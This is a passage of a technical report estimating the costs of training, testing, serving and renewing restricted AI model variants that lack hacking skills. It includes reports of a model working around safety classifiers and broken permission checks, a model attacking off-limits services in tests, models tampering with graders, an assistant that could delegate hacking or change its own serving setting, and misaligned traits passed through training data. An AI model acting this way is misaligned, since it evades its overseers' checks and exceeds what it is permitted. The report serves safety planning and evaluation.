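### Combining modules

With four modules, GRAM can produce sixteen profiles if the modules work together. During training, no more than one was active at a time. Roland and colleagues tested whether they work together by switching on all four, the configuration a flagship model would use.

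| Configuration | General text | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, virology module only | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GRAM, all four modules | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| LoRA, virology adapter only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LoRA, all four adapters | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The GRAM modules combined fairly well, while the LoRA adapters interfered badly with one another. This is the strongest reason for a lab that wants many profiles to prefer GRAM. It matters less for a lab that wants only two, because it can train a single adapter on the whole forget set and has nothing to combine.

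In other respects the two methods are close. Roland and colleagues reported in an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML that an earlier version of GRAM preserved capabilities better than LoRA. The final paper found no such advantage in the main experiment, where LoRA had a better mixture of data. When the researchers trained adapters with GRAM's rules and small MLPs with LoRA's, the results depended on the training rules and hardly at all on the kind of added weights. They do not know why GRAM's modules combine better.

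*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a similar method, NULLs, developed at about the same time. According to Roland and colleagues, it uses sparse masks to tie specific facts to parameters that a developer can delete later. Ghosal and colleagues isolated many individual facts at one model size, while GRAM isolates a few broad capabilities at several sizes, so GRAM is the closer fit for a lab that wants to remove hacking as a whole. GRAM also limits how often sensitive text updates the shared parameters, which should make removal cleaner, but nobody has tested the two methods side by side.

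### When half the labels are missing

All these methods rely on labels, and a classifier always misses some sensitive text. Gradient routing may reduce the effect of these misses, because once a module starts to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to update the module more than the rest of the model. Researchers call this absorption.

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage with the bilingual stories, treating Spanish as the forget set. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, which means less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

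Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the dual-use data and trained 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general data. GRAM kept every module active on that text and updated all parameters.

| Method | General text | Removed domains | After elicitation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

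GRAM removed far more than the alternatives, but about 60% of its advantage disappeared after the elicitation test. Some knowledge from the unlabelled text had evidently stayed in the core, where a little training could bring it out. The researchers also had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual relative size to get a good result, so a lab would probably have to tune the design to the quality of its labels.

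They removed the labels at random, which is an easier test than real labelling errors would be. A classifier trained on scientific papers might miss nearly all the hacking advice in forum posts, leaving the module with almost no labelled examples of that style to specialise in. It is not known whether absorption would still work in that case. The main benefit of absorption would be reliability rather than savings, since labelling accounts for under 1% of the budget for a large model.

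### How much a single run saves

Roland and colleagues report that GRAM uses one-fifth as much training compute as filtering. Their comparison below is for five profiles and gives values as multiples of those for an ordinary 800-million-parameter model. The parameter counts for GRAM and LoRA follow from the sizes of the modules.

| Method | Training compute | Stored parameters | Active parameters, one sensitive domain |
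|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Full copies of a filtered base | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 1 | about 1.25 | about 1.06 |
| GRAM | 1 | about 1.25 | about 1.06 |

The saving is a factor of five because there are five profiles. Training n filtered models costs n times as much as training one, while GRAM costs the same for any n. A lab that wants one flagship and one restricted assistant would otherwise train two models, so GRAM halves its training cost. With sixteen profiles, the saving would be a factor of sixteen, if the lab had a use for all of them.

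Even the factor of two is slightly generous, because the flagship comes out of the same run and shares any loss of general performance. If its compute ratio on general text is r, the lab would have to train for roughly 1/r times as long to make up for it, and the saving falls to

n × r

For two profiles, this gives 1.92 if the flagship has one module active and r is 0.96, or 1.80 if it has four modules active and r is 0.90. The options for the $20 million model compare as follows, with $160,000 for labelling in each case.

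| Route to a flagship and a restricted variant | Pretraining cost | Flagship's ratio on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Two full runs, one on filtered data | $40.2 million | 1.00 |
| GRAM, one module | $20.2 million | about 0.96 |
| GRAM, four modules | $20.2 million | about 0.90 |
| LoRA on a filtered base, one adapter | $20.2 million | about 0.95 |
| Ordinary flagship and a filtered model a tenth the size | $22.2 million | 1.00 |

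The ratios come from the 800-million-parameter models and have margins of error of about 0.03 to 0.05, so the loss with one module might be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly a tenth. A ratio of 0.96 means losing the equivalent of $800,000 of training, and a ratio of 0.90 means losing $2 million. A developer might consider the loss much more costly than that, because a slightly worse flagship affects every customer, including those who never use the restricted version. A second training run costs more but doesn't make the flagship worse.

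The last row of the table shows little advantage for GRAM. A lab that can accept a small restricted model would save $2 million by using GRAM, but the flagship would lose about the same amount with four modules active. GRAM has a clear advantage only if the lab wants several restricted versions or needs the assistant to be nearly as capable as the flagship, as alignment research probably requires.

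The modules also make the flagship larger. At the module sizes in this experiment, a single module adds about 6% to the parameters run for every token, and all four together add about 25%.

### What nobody has tried

All the results for GRAM and SGTM are based on prediction loss, and no one has tested whether a GRAM model without its cybersecurity module can find a flaw in a program or write a working exploit.

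Roland and colleagues also have not put a GRAM model through post-training, so they do not know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would preserve the separation between modules or weaken it. If a lab trained a GRAM flagship on security tasks like those that Moonshot cut, with every parameter free to change, some of the skill could end up in the core, where deleting the module would not remove it. The lab could freeze the core during those tasks, or run them only on the flagship's copy, but it would then have two models to post-train.

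Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

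## Post-training, testing and serving each variant

A base model that lacks hacking knowledge is only a text predictor. Before researchers can use it, the lab has to post-train it, test it and find chips to run it on. Companies that offer paired versions today avoid much of this work because the versions split very late in the process.

### Where existing variants diverge

In Anthropic's later Fable and Mythos pairs, as in the first, the two models differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with identical weights, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes their successors as the same underlying model. The safeguards make little difference to permitted work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agents on scientific tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*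 reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The safeguards do add a running cost, because Anthropic has to keep two older models in service. Most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the Daybreak programme, which gives approved security professionals two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level guards around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, and leaves the model unchanged. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built by training Sol further on specialised hacking tasks and teaching it to refuse less. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out in November 2026. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, and OpenAI's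 *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the training also taught the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

| Pair | Pretraining | Post-training | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos (5, 5.1 and 5.2) | Same | Same | Different |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard and Daybreak Blue | Same | Same | Different |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Same | Extra for Cyber | Different |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | Same, by Riley's account | Extra for Cyber | Different |

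None of these pairs needed a second pretraining run, and the more restricted version in each pair still has the skill. OpenAI's specialist models also add hacking skill to a copy, which is the opposite of what a restricted research assistant would need. They are still useful precedents for cost, because OpenAI had to train, test and serve each one as a separate set of weights.

A lab might want a deeper restriction than Anthropic's guards for an assistant that works on the lab's own systems. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while trying to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but an assistant that runs all day produces so many completions that it could still happen repeatedly.

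### What post-training costs

The few public figures for reinforcement learning's share of training compute rise steeply. *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of turning the base model DeepSeek-V3 into the Chinese reasoning model R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. That is about 5% of the 2.79 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. By December 2025, DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model gave a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. xAI had already announced in July 2025 that it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. More recent figures are missing. OpenAI mentions a "large frontier RL run" that it restarted on August 28, 2026, but doesn't say how much compute it used.

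For the $20 million model from the earlier examples, these shares come to about $1 million, $2 million and $20 million. The last figure applies if xAI's comparison refers to chip time. If it refers to FLOP, the cost could reach $50 million, because chips run at lower utilisation during reinforcement learning.

Post-training therefore limits how much a lab can save by sharing a pretraining run. Let ρ be the cost of post-training one model as a share of the cost of pretraining. Training n models separately costs n × (1 + ρ), in units of one pretraining run. Sharing the pretraining and post-training each model separately costs 1 + n × ρ. The saving is the ratio of the two:

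n × (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 + n × ρ)

| Post-training as a share of pretraining | Saving for two models | Saving for five models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times | 5.0 times |
| 5% | 1.9 times | 4.2 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 3.7 times |
| 100% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |

The top row of the table shows the fivefold saving that Roland and colleagues report for GRAM. A lab that divided its training between pre-training and post-training as xAI does would lose most of that saving unless it could also share the post-training across variants.

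### What the two models can share

For each variant, a lab can reuse its practice tasks, the simulated computers on which the model attempts them, the programs that grade the attempts, and the training code. It must remove the tasks that teach hacking, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These materials are expensive. *Silicon Valley Bets Big on "Environments" to Train AI Agents* (Zeff, 2025) cites a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such training environments within a year.

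The training itself is harder to share. A lab that uses unlearning to remove hacking skills from a copy of the finished flagship avoids a second round of post-training, but the skills may still be in the weights. The lab could instead train one model on all the harmless tasks first, set aside a copy as the research assistant, and then train only the flagship on security tasks. The assistant would cost almost nothing extra to train, apart from a final round of training on how to behave. But the flagship would get all its security practice at the end, and it is unknown how much that would weaken it.

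The lab can also train the model on worked solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues had R1 write about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a model trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they would total 4 billion tokens. One pass over them would cost about $5,300 for the $20 million model. Writing them would cost $160,000 at the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's output, and a lab would pay less than that to use its own model. The total is far below the $2 million or more that reinforcement learning would cost, but this method has an unrestricted model write the restricted model's training data.

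### How a removed capability can return

Ordinary coding tasks can teach a model some hacking. When a practice environment has a flaw, exploiting it may be the quickest way to a high score. A model that learns to tamper with the grading program is practising something close to hacking, even if every task looks harmless. Ordinary debugging practice probably teaches some hacking too, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lab can screen its tasks for security content, but it can't remove everything that teaches hacking without removing much of what makes the assistant a good programmer. It can also run a cheap hacking test at intervals during training and stop training when the model's score starts to rise.

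Tools are a second way for the restricted hacking ability to return. If the model can search the web during training, it will sometimes find exploit write-ups, and reinforcement learning will reward it for using them well. Even if the weights learn nothing, the assistant can still look facts up. A research assistant may also be able to call other models. If one of these is the flagship without its safeguards, the assistant can delegate the hacking to it, and the lab will have paid for a restriction that one line of code bypasses.

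The flagship's worked solutions may contain hacking techniques, which a filter can look for, but they may also carry traits that no filter can find. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded everything except numbers in the required format, then trained a second copy of the same model on 10,000 of the sequences. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

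Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Even after they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its sequences, the student gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Traits also spread through program code and step-by-step reasoning, which resemble real post-training data much more closely than number sequences do.

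This happened only when teacher and student started from the same or nearly the same weights. Sequences from a model in a different family had no reliable effect. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI says share an initialisation and which could pass preferences to each other.

A short calculation explains the condition. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J list how strongly each weight affects the output on some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J·Δ. One training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights in proportion to (J·Δ) × J. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

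(J·Δ) × (J·Δ) = (J·Δ)²

which is never negative. Suppose there are two weights, the teacher's changed by 0.3 and 0.1, and an input about numbers depends on them with strengths 1 and 2. The teacher's output moves by 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. The student's step is proportional to (0.5, 1.0), and its product with the teacher's change is 0.25, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction although the input has nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the product can come out positive or negative.

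The condition matters for the choice of method because an unlearned copy, a GRAM model without its cybersecurity module and a filtered base that later became the flagship all share starting weights with the unrestricted version. A model that the lab pretrained separately from a different random seed does not share them, and choosing another seed costs nothing.

It is unclear whether hacking skill can spread this way. The traits in the language experiments were preferences and attitudes, which are much simpler than the ability to write an exploit. Cloud and colleagues did transfer a skill in one toy experiment, in which a small network learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits after training only on images of random noise, with a teacher's extra outputs as the targets. But those targets were exact numerical outputs, which contain far more information than a written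 solution. An assistant trained on text from a lab's flagship is more likely to pick up bad habits, such as a willingness to cheat on tests, than hacking skill, and the lab should check for these habits separately.

### What each variant's tests have to show

A model that refuses to hack can look like one that can't. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking help, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the external safeguards around Sol raised its rate only to 2.0%, so most of the refusals came from its training. Yet Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, where an agent has to develop a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit within 300 turns. To measure ability, a lab needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards and used it to test Mythos 5.1's skill at influence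 campaigns. A variant with its own weights needs its own non-refusing version, which takes another small training run.

| What the lab has to show | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are missing | Multiple-choice questions | WMDP-Cyber |
| The skill is missing | Hacking tasks in a sandbox | ExploitGym, ExploitBench |
| The removal survives further training | Elicitation test | Retraining on hacking text or tasks |
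| Tools don't restore the skill | Hacking tasks with manuals and web search | ExploitGym with added documents |
| Research skill remains | Coding and research tasks | FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science |
| The model behaves well | Alignment and misuse tests | SHADE-Arena, for covert side tasks |

A lab can skip many of these tests if its versions share weights. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5's alignment would be similar because the underlying model was the same. OpenAI could not assume this of GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it evaluated the model's hacking ability again before launch. In the new tests, the model was worse than Sol at finding and reporting flaws in an open-ended search, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. A research assistant could lose a useful habit in the same way, and a test of general knowledge would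 not reveal the loss.

Labs also retest variants outside their speciality. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life-sciences model, lists eight biological and chemical risk evaluations and includes sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A lab building a model without hacking skill would similarly want to know whether the model's biology skills had changed.

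### What the tests cost

Running standard tests is cheap. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. That is $1.84 per run and about $4,400 per model. Agents now work on much longer tasks, so a run can cost far more.

Rare behaviour is expensive to rule out. Riley reports on a test in which OpenAI gave models a difficult task near services that were easy to break into but off limits. GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. If a lab sees no violations in N runs, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ N. Showing that an assistant's rate is below 0.07% would therefore take about 4,300 runs without a violation. Those runs would cost $7,900 at $1.84 each, or $430,000 at $100 each, a plausible price for a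 long task.

The cost of an elicitation test depends on the kind of attack it simulates. Retraining the $20 million model on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attacks, would cost about $400, or $4,000 to try ten learning rates. But hacking is largely a practical skill, and a serious attacker would use reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. A test that did the same, with 5% as much compute as a $2 million post-training stage, would cost $100,000. The reinforcement learning test is more informative for an assistant that the lab intends to keep training.

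Labor is the other large expense. Anthropic ran an external bug bounty for Fable 5's guards that took more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the guards on nearly any request. At an assumed $100 an hour, that work costs at least $100,000. Building new tests takes even longer. For *HCAST* (2025), a set of software tasks from the evaluation group METR, skilled people spent more than 1,500 hours on 563 attempts to measure how long the tasks take humans. A lab pays for these measurements once and can reuse them for every variant.

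By these figures, the hacking-related tests for one variant of the $20 million model would cost roughly $200,000 to $650,000, not counting the salaries of the lab's own evaluators. Developers rarely publish how much staff time an evaluation takes, and salaries could easily exceed the other testing costs. Testing would then cost more than unlearning or filtering, but much less than a second pretraining run.

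### Why a lightly used model wastes chips

Chips have to read the model's weights from memory to write each token. The $20 million model has 200 gigabytes of weights, so it needs at least three Nvidia H800 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A lab would probably use a server with eight, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Together the eight chips can read about 26.8 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 7.5 milliseconds and a single user gets at most 134 tokens a second. At $2 per chip-hour, the server costs $16 an hour, or $33 per million tokens at that speed.

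Batching makes this much cheaper because the server reads the weights once to write the next token for many users. With 64 users in a batch, it produces up to 8,600 tokens a second and the cost falls to about $0.52 per million tokens. The arithmetic for 64 tokens takes less than 2 milliseconds at peak speed, so it fits within the time the chips spend reading memory. These are ideal figures, since they ignore the time needed to read each user's text.

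Suppose a restricted assistant generates a million tokens a day for each of 300 researchers. One server can generate about 740 million tokens in 24 hours, more than twice the 300 million required. But if all the work falls within eight hours, the assistant must generate 10,400 tokens a second, which takes two servers. A third server covers breakdowns. The three servers cost about $1,150 a day and run at 13% of their capacity. On servers that the flagship keeps busy around the clock, the same tokens would cost about $155. Separate weights therefore make serving more than seven times as expensive, but the difference is only about $360,000 a year.

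Serving a larger model to few users wastes more server capacity. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory, although it may use only a tenth of those parameters on each token, so one copy takes four servers. One working copy and one spare would cost $1.1 million a year, even with hardly any users.

### Serving variants together

Two versions can share servers if they differ only in an adapter. For each user, the server has to calculate

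W × x + B × (A × x)

where x is the model's current activation, W belongs to the base, and B and A belong to the adapter. The first product uses the same weights for everyone, so the server can calculate it for the whole batch. Only the second, much smaller product differs between users.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built on this principle. The system keeps all adapters in the server's ordinary memory and copies the ones that current requests need onto the chip. Because adapters and users' texts vary in size, it divides the chip's free memory into small pages that can hold either. Special routines process adapters of different sizes in the same batch. The system served 2,000 adapters on a single chip, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program that had only basic support for adapters at the time.

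A lab with one restricted assistant needs only a small part of this. If it uses the filtered base model as the assistant and adds an adapter to turn it into the flagship, it can process requests for both in the same batches. An adapter with 6% as many parameters as the base takes up 12 gigabytes, compared with 200 for a second model, and the lab doesn't have to keep idle servers for the assistant. GRAM's modules should allow the same arrangement, with the lab switching them on or off for each request.

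However, this arrangement weakens the restriction, because the hacking adapter sits on the same machines as the assistant and a single setting decides which requests use it. A software error could turn the adapter on for the assistant, and an assistant with access to the serving code could change the setting itself. For a few hundred researchers, $360,000 a year may be a reasonable price for running the two on separate machines.

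Idle chips hardly matter when a model is heavily used. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. For 300 researchers and 250 working days, that comes to $180 million a year, nine times the cost of pretraining the model in the example. Most of this would not be a cost of the restriction, since the researchers would otherwise use the flagship. But if the restricted assistant needed 5% more tokens to do the same work, it would add $9 million a year, which could be more than the cost of all the tests and spare servers together. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more tokens than Sol because it reasons at greater length.

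## Keeping restricted variants current across model generations

A restricted variant starts to fall behind when the lab replaces its flagship. The lab can then update the variant or let its researchers work with an older model. The cost of updating depends mainly on how much earlier work the lab can reuse and whether the new flagship has a newly pretrained base.

### What carries over and what does not

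When a lab changes models, it can reuse the work that describes the restricted subject, including document labels, keyword lists, filter classifiers, forget and retain texts, hacking tests and training code. A lab that has labelled its text only has to filter what it adds. If a fifth of the next corpus is new, filtering costs about $32,000 instead of the $160,000 estimated earlier for the whole corpus. Safeguards outside the weights can carry over too. For example, Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

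The weights of an adapter, a GRAM module or an unlearned copy do not carry over to a newly pretrained model, which stores its knowledge differently. Settings do not carry over either. For example, the RMU retain weight was 5,000 for one open model and 7 for another. Even training examples can become less effective if the lab derived them from a particular model. *AMUN* (2025) describes an unlearning method for image classifiers that uses slightly altered images. After several rounds of unlearning, images computed on the original model worked less well than images recomputed on the updated one.

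Developers can reuse tests across model generations, but the tests become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. Such a test can still show when a restricted variant has kept its hacking skill, but it can't measure the full gap between the variant and a flagship with a perfect score.

Old checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training, may also help with unlearning. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) tests a method that uses them. The researchers trained a small Llama model on facts about fictitious authors, then on general web text, then on the same facts again. With checkpoints from before the model first saw the facts, the method gave results close to those of a model that had never seen them. Later checkpoints gave worse results. A model picks up hacking knowledge throughout pretraining, so a lab would have a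 checkpoint without it only if it had filtered the data from the start.

### How often a new base arrives

A lab needs to repeat filtered pretraining only when a new model has a new base. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by post-training Kimi K3 further, so a lab with a filtered version of K3 could have kept its filtered base and repeated only the later stages.

Releases are now very frequent. Tech Jack Solutions counts seven Anthropic models from November 24, 2025 to June 9, 2026, an average of one every five weeks. That count includes several product lines. Within the Fable line, version 5 came out on June 9, 5.1 in September and 5.2 on November 9, about 11 weeks apart on average. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5 and GPT-5.5 on April 23, and began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Counting GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6,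 which came out in between, OpenAI's releases averaged seven and a half weeks apart.

Neither company has clearly said which of these models had a new base. For Anthropic, the best public clue is each model's training-data cutoff. The cutoffs below come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and *Claude Fable 5*. The April and May release dates come from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*.

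| Model | Release | Training data up to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | June 2026 |

Opus 4.6 has the same cutoff as Opus 4.5, and Anthropic gives a cutoff of May 2026 for Opus 5. The cutoff therefore moved by five months, then by four or five. If each move came with a new base model, Anthropic pretrained a new one roughly every four to five months, and Opus 4.6 and 4.8 probably each reused an existing one.

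Training cutoffs are weak evidence of whether two models share a base. A developer can move the cutoff by training an old base on newer text. Two models can also have the same cutoff but different bases. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 probably do, since Fable 5 belongs to a more capable class and sells at twice the price. There is even less evidence about OpenAI's models. The company credits GPT-6 Astra partly to "big bets across pre-training", which suggests a new base but doesn't confirm one.

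### Four ways to train the next variant

The table compares the main options for the $20 million model from the earlier examples, assuming the lab has 10,000 chips available at $2 per chip-hour.

| Renewal method | Compute cost | Time on the chips | Separate post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain again on filtered data | $20.2 million | 6 weeks | Yes |
| Unlearn a copy of the new flagship | about $2,000, with basic tests | Under a day | No |
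| Distil into a model of equal size, on 15 trillion tokens | $26.7 million | 8 weeks | Yes |
| Distil into a model half the size, on 1.5 trillion tokens | $1.7 million | 4 days | Yes |
| Continue pretraining the old filtered base, on 1.5 trillion tokens | $2 million | 4 days | Yes |

If separate post-training cost a tenth as much as pretraining, it would add $2 million and at least four more days. Testing and repairs would add a week or more to most of these options.

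A new training run on filtered data is expensive, but the lab can start it at the same time as the flagship's run. With enough chips, the restricted variant could be ready on the same day as the flagship. However, the lab might discover a mistake in the filter only after it has paid for the run, and correcting it would take another six weeks.

Unlearning can't begin until the flagship is finished, but it is quick enough to add little delay. For each new flagship, the lab has to search for new settings and check again for damage to related skills. A lab that releases models as often as Anthropic or OpenAI would do this five to ten times a year. The training would still cost almost nothing, but the full set of hacking tests, at $200,000 or more per variant, could cost over a million dollars a year.

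Distillation also can't start until the flagship is trained and the teacher has then gone through unlearning. A lab therefore can't avoid the delay by working in parallel, as it can with filtering. The short distillation in the table is fast enough that the delay doesn't matter much, but the UNDO experiments suggest that a student may need far more text, which would take longer.

Continued pretraining takes last year's restricted base and trains it on new filtered text. Even a short stage can improve the model substantially. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. After 929,000 steps of general pretraining, it solved 24.4% of a set of school mathematics problems. Another 12,000 steps (about 1% as many) on selected data raised this to 65.5%. The data included material chosen to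 improve mathematics, so a general update would probably gain less per step.

A variant built by further training an old base keeps that base's size and architecture, so it can't match a flagship that is larger or better designed. Training only on new text tends to make a model forget older material, so part of the training budget has to go to repeating that material. What the model learned from hacking text that earlier filters missed stays in the weights, and each new round of training can add more.

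Continued pretraining works much better on a filtered base model than on an unlearned one. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data can restore forgotten content, whereas the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models withstood such training. A lab that relies on unlearning should therefore start again from the new flagship model.

### Transferring weight differences

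A lab might avoid much of this training by reusing the change it made to an earlier model. It subtracts the old model's weights before the change from its weights afterwards, and adds the difference to the new model:

new variant = new model + (old variant − old model)

If unlearning moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.42, the difference is −0.08. Adding that difference to a corresponding weight of 0.53 in a new model gives 0.45. The calculation takes minutes but requires both models to have the same architecture, and it helps only if the weight has a similar function in both.

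Lin and colleagues used this method to transfer post-training from Meta's Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1, using the 8-billion-parameter version of each. They subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 base model from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model.

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Base plus the 3.0 difference | Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
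| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |

The new base followed instructions as well as Meta's own version without further training. It gained only about a third of the improvement in competition mathematics, probably because Meta had improved its post-training between versions and the old difference couldn't include those changes.

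How well the method works depends on how far apart the models are. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same mathematics data, then applied the weight changes from each checkpoint to the others. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on school mathematics before fine-tuning. Adding the weight changes from the checkpoint just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly better than the 75.5% from fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly. The score fell to 19.6% when the changes came from the earliest checkpoint.

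Further fine-tuning raised the score to 78.6% even from that poor start. Lin and colleagues therefore propose carrying the difference forward and fine-tuning again at every release. On the last checkpoint, this gave 77.5%, compared with 75.6% for fine-tuning from scratch, and training converged faster. A lab could use the approach to shorten the post-training of a restricted variant when the new base model is closely related to the old one.

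Fine-tuning is much harder to transfer between models that were pretrained separately. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello et al., 2025) reports a transfer between two image models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. The transfer raised the second model's average accuracy on five tasks from 54.4% to 54.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 94.7%. Between two versions of T5, a Google language model, the transfer lowered the average from 43.5% to 42.1%.

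Rinaldi and colleagues recovered part of the loss by filtering the difference. They ran a few labelled examples through the new model and calculated whether raising or lowering each weight would improve its answers. They then kept only the old changes that went in the same direction. If the stored changes to two weights are +0.3 and −0.2, and increasing both weights would improve the new model's answers, the method applies only the +0.3. With 50 examples per class, T5's average rose to 58.5%, still far below the 89.4% from full fine-tuning. For models of different widths, *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) proposes matching the effect on activations instead of on individual weights.

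### Reusing an unlearning update

These experiments added skills, but a restricted variant needs a removal to carry over. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. Their method, K-FADE, estimates how sensitive the model's ordinary outputs are to each combination of weight changes. It then moves the weights in the direction that most suppresses the forget set for a given disturbance to those outputs. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, and the general knowledge score fell by about one point.

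The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned model for 200 steps on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or part of the forget set. They did the same to models unlearned with RMU and another method. In most cases, nearly all the biology performance returned, though K-FADE resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than the others. Adding the stored K-FADE update to the fine-tuned model suppressed the knowledge again, even after training on the forget set. The updates from the other two methods worked less well when reapplied.

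A lab that fine-tunes its assistant every month could add the stored update after each round instead of searching for new settings, although it would still have to test the result.

The experiment covers only small changes to one base model, since two hundred steps at a low learning rate move the weights far less than a new pretraining run would. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) found that an update which removed a backdoor, a planted response to a hidden trigger, also removed the same backdoor from image models trained on other datasets. But a backdoor is far simpler than the ability to hack, and ordinary fine-tuning transfers badly between separately trained models, so a lab should expect to compute a new unlearning update for every new base.

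### Old maps of a changed model

Some methods save effort by first locating the parts of a model that produce a capability, then changing only those parts. A lab could save more if it could reuse those locations after an update. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Navigating by Old Maps* by fine-tuning two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly traced each task's circuit, the parts and connections that contribute most to the answers.

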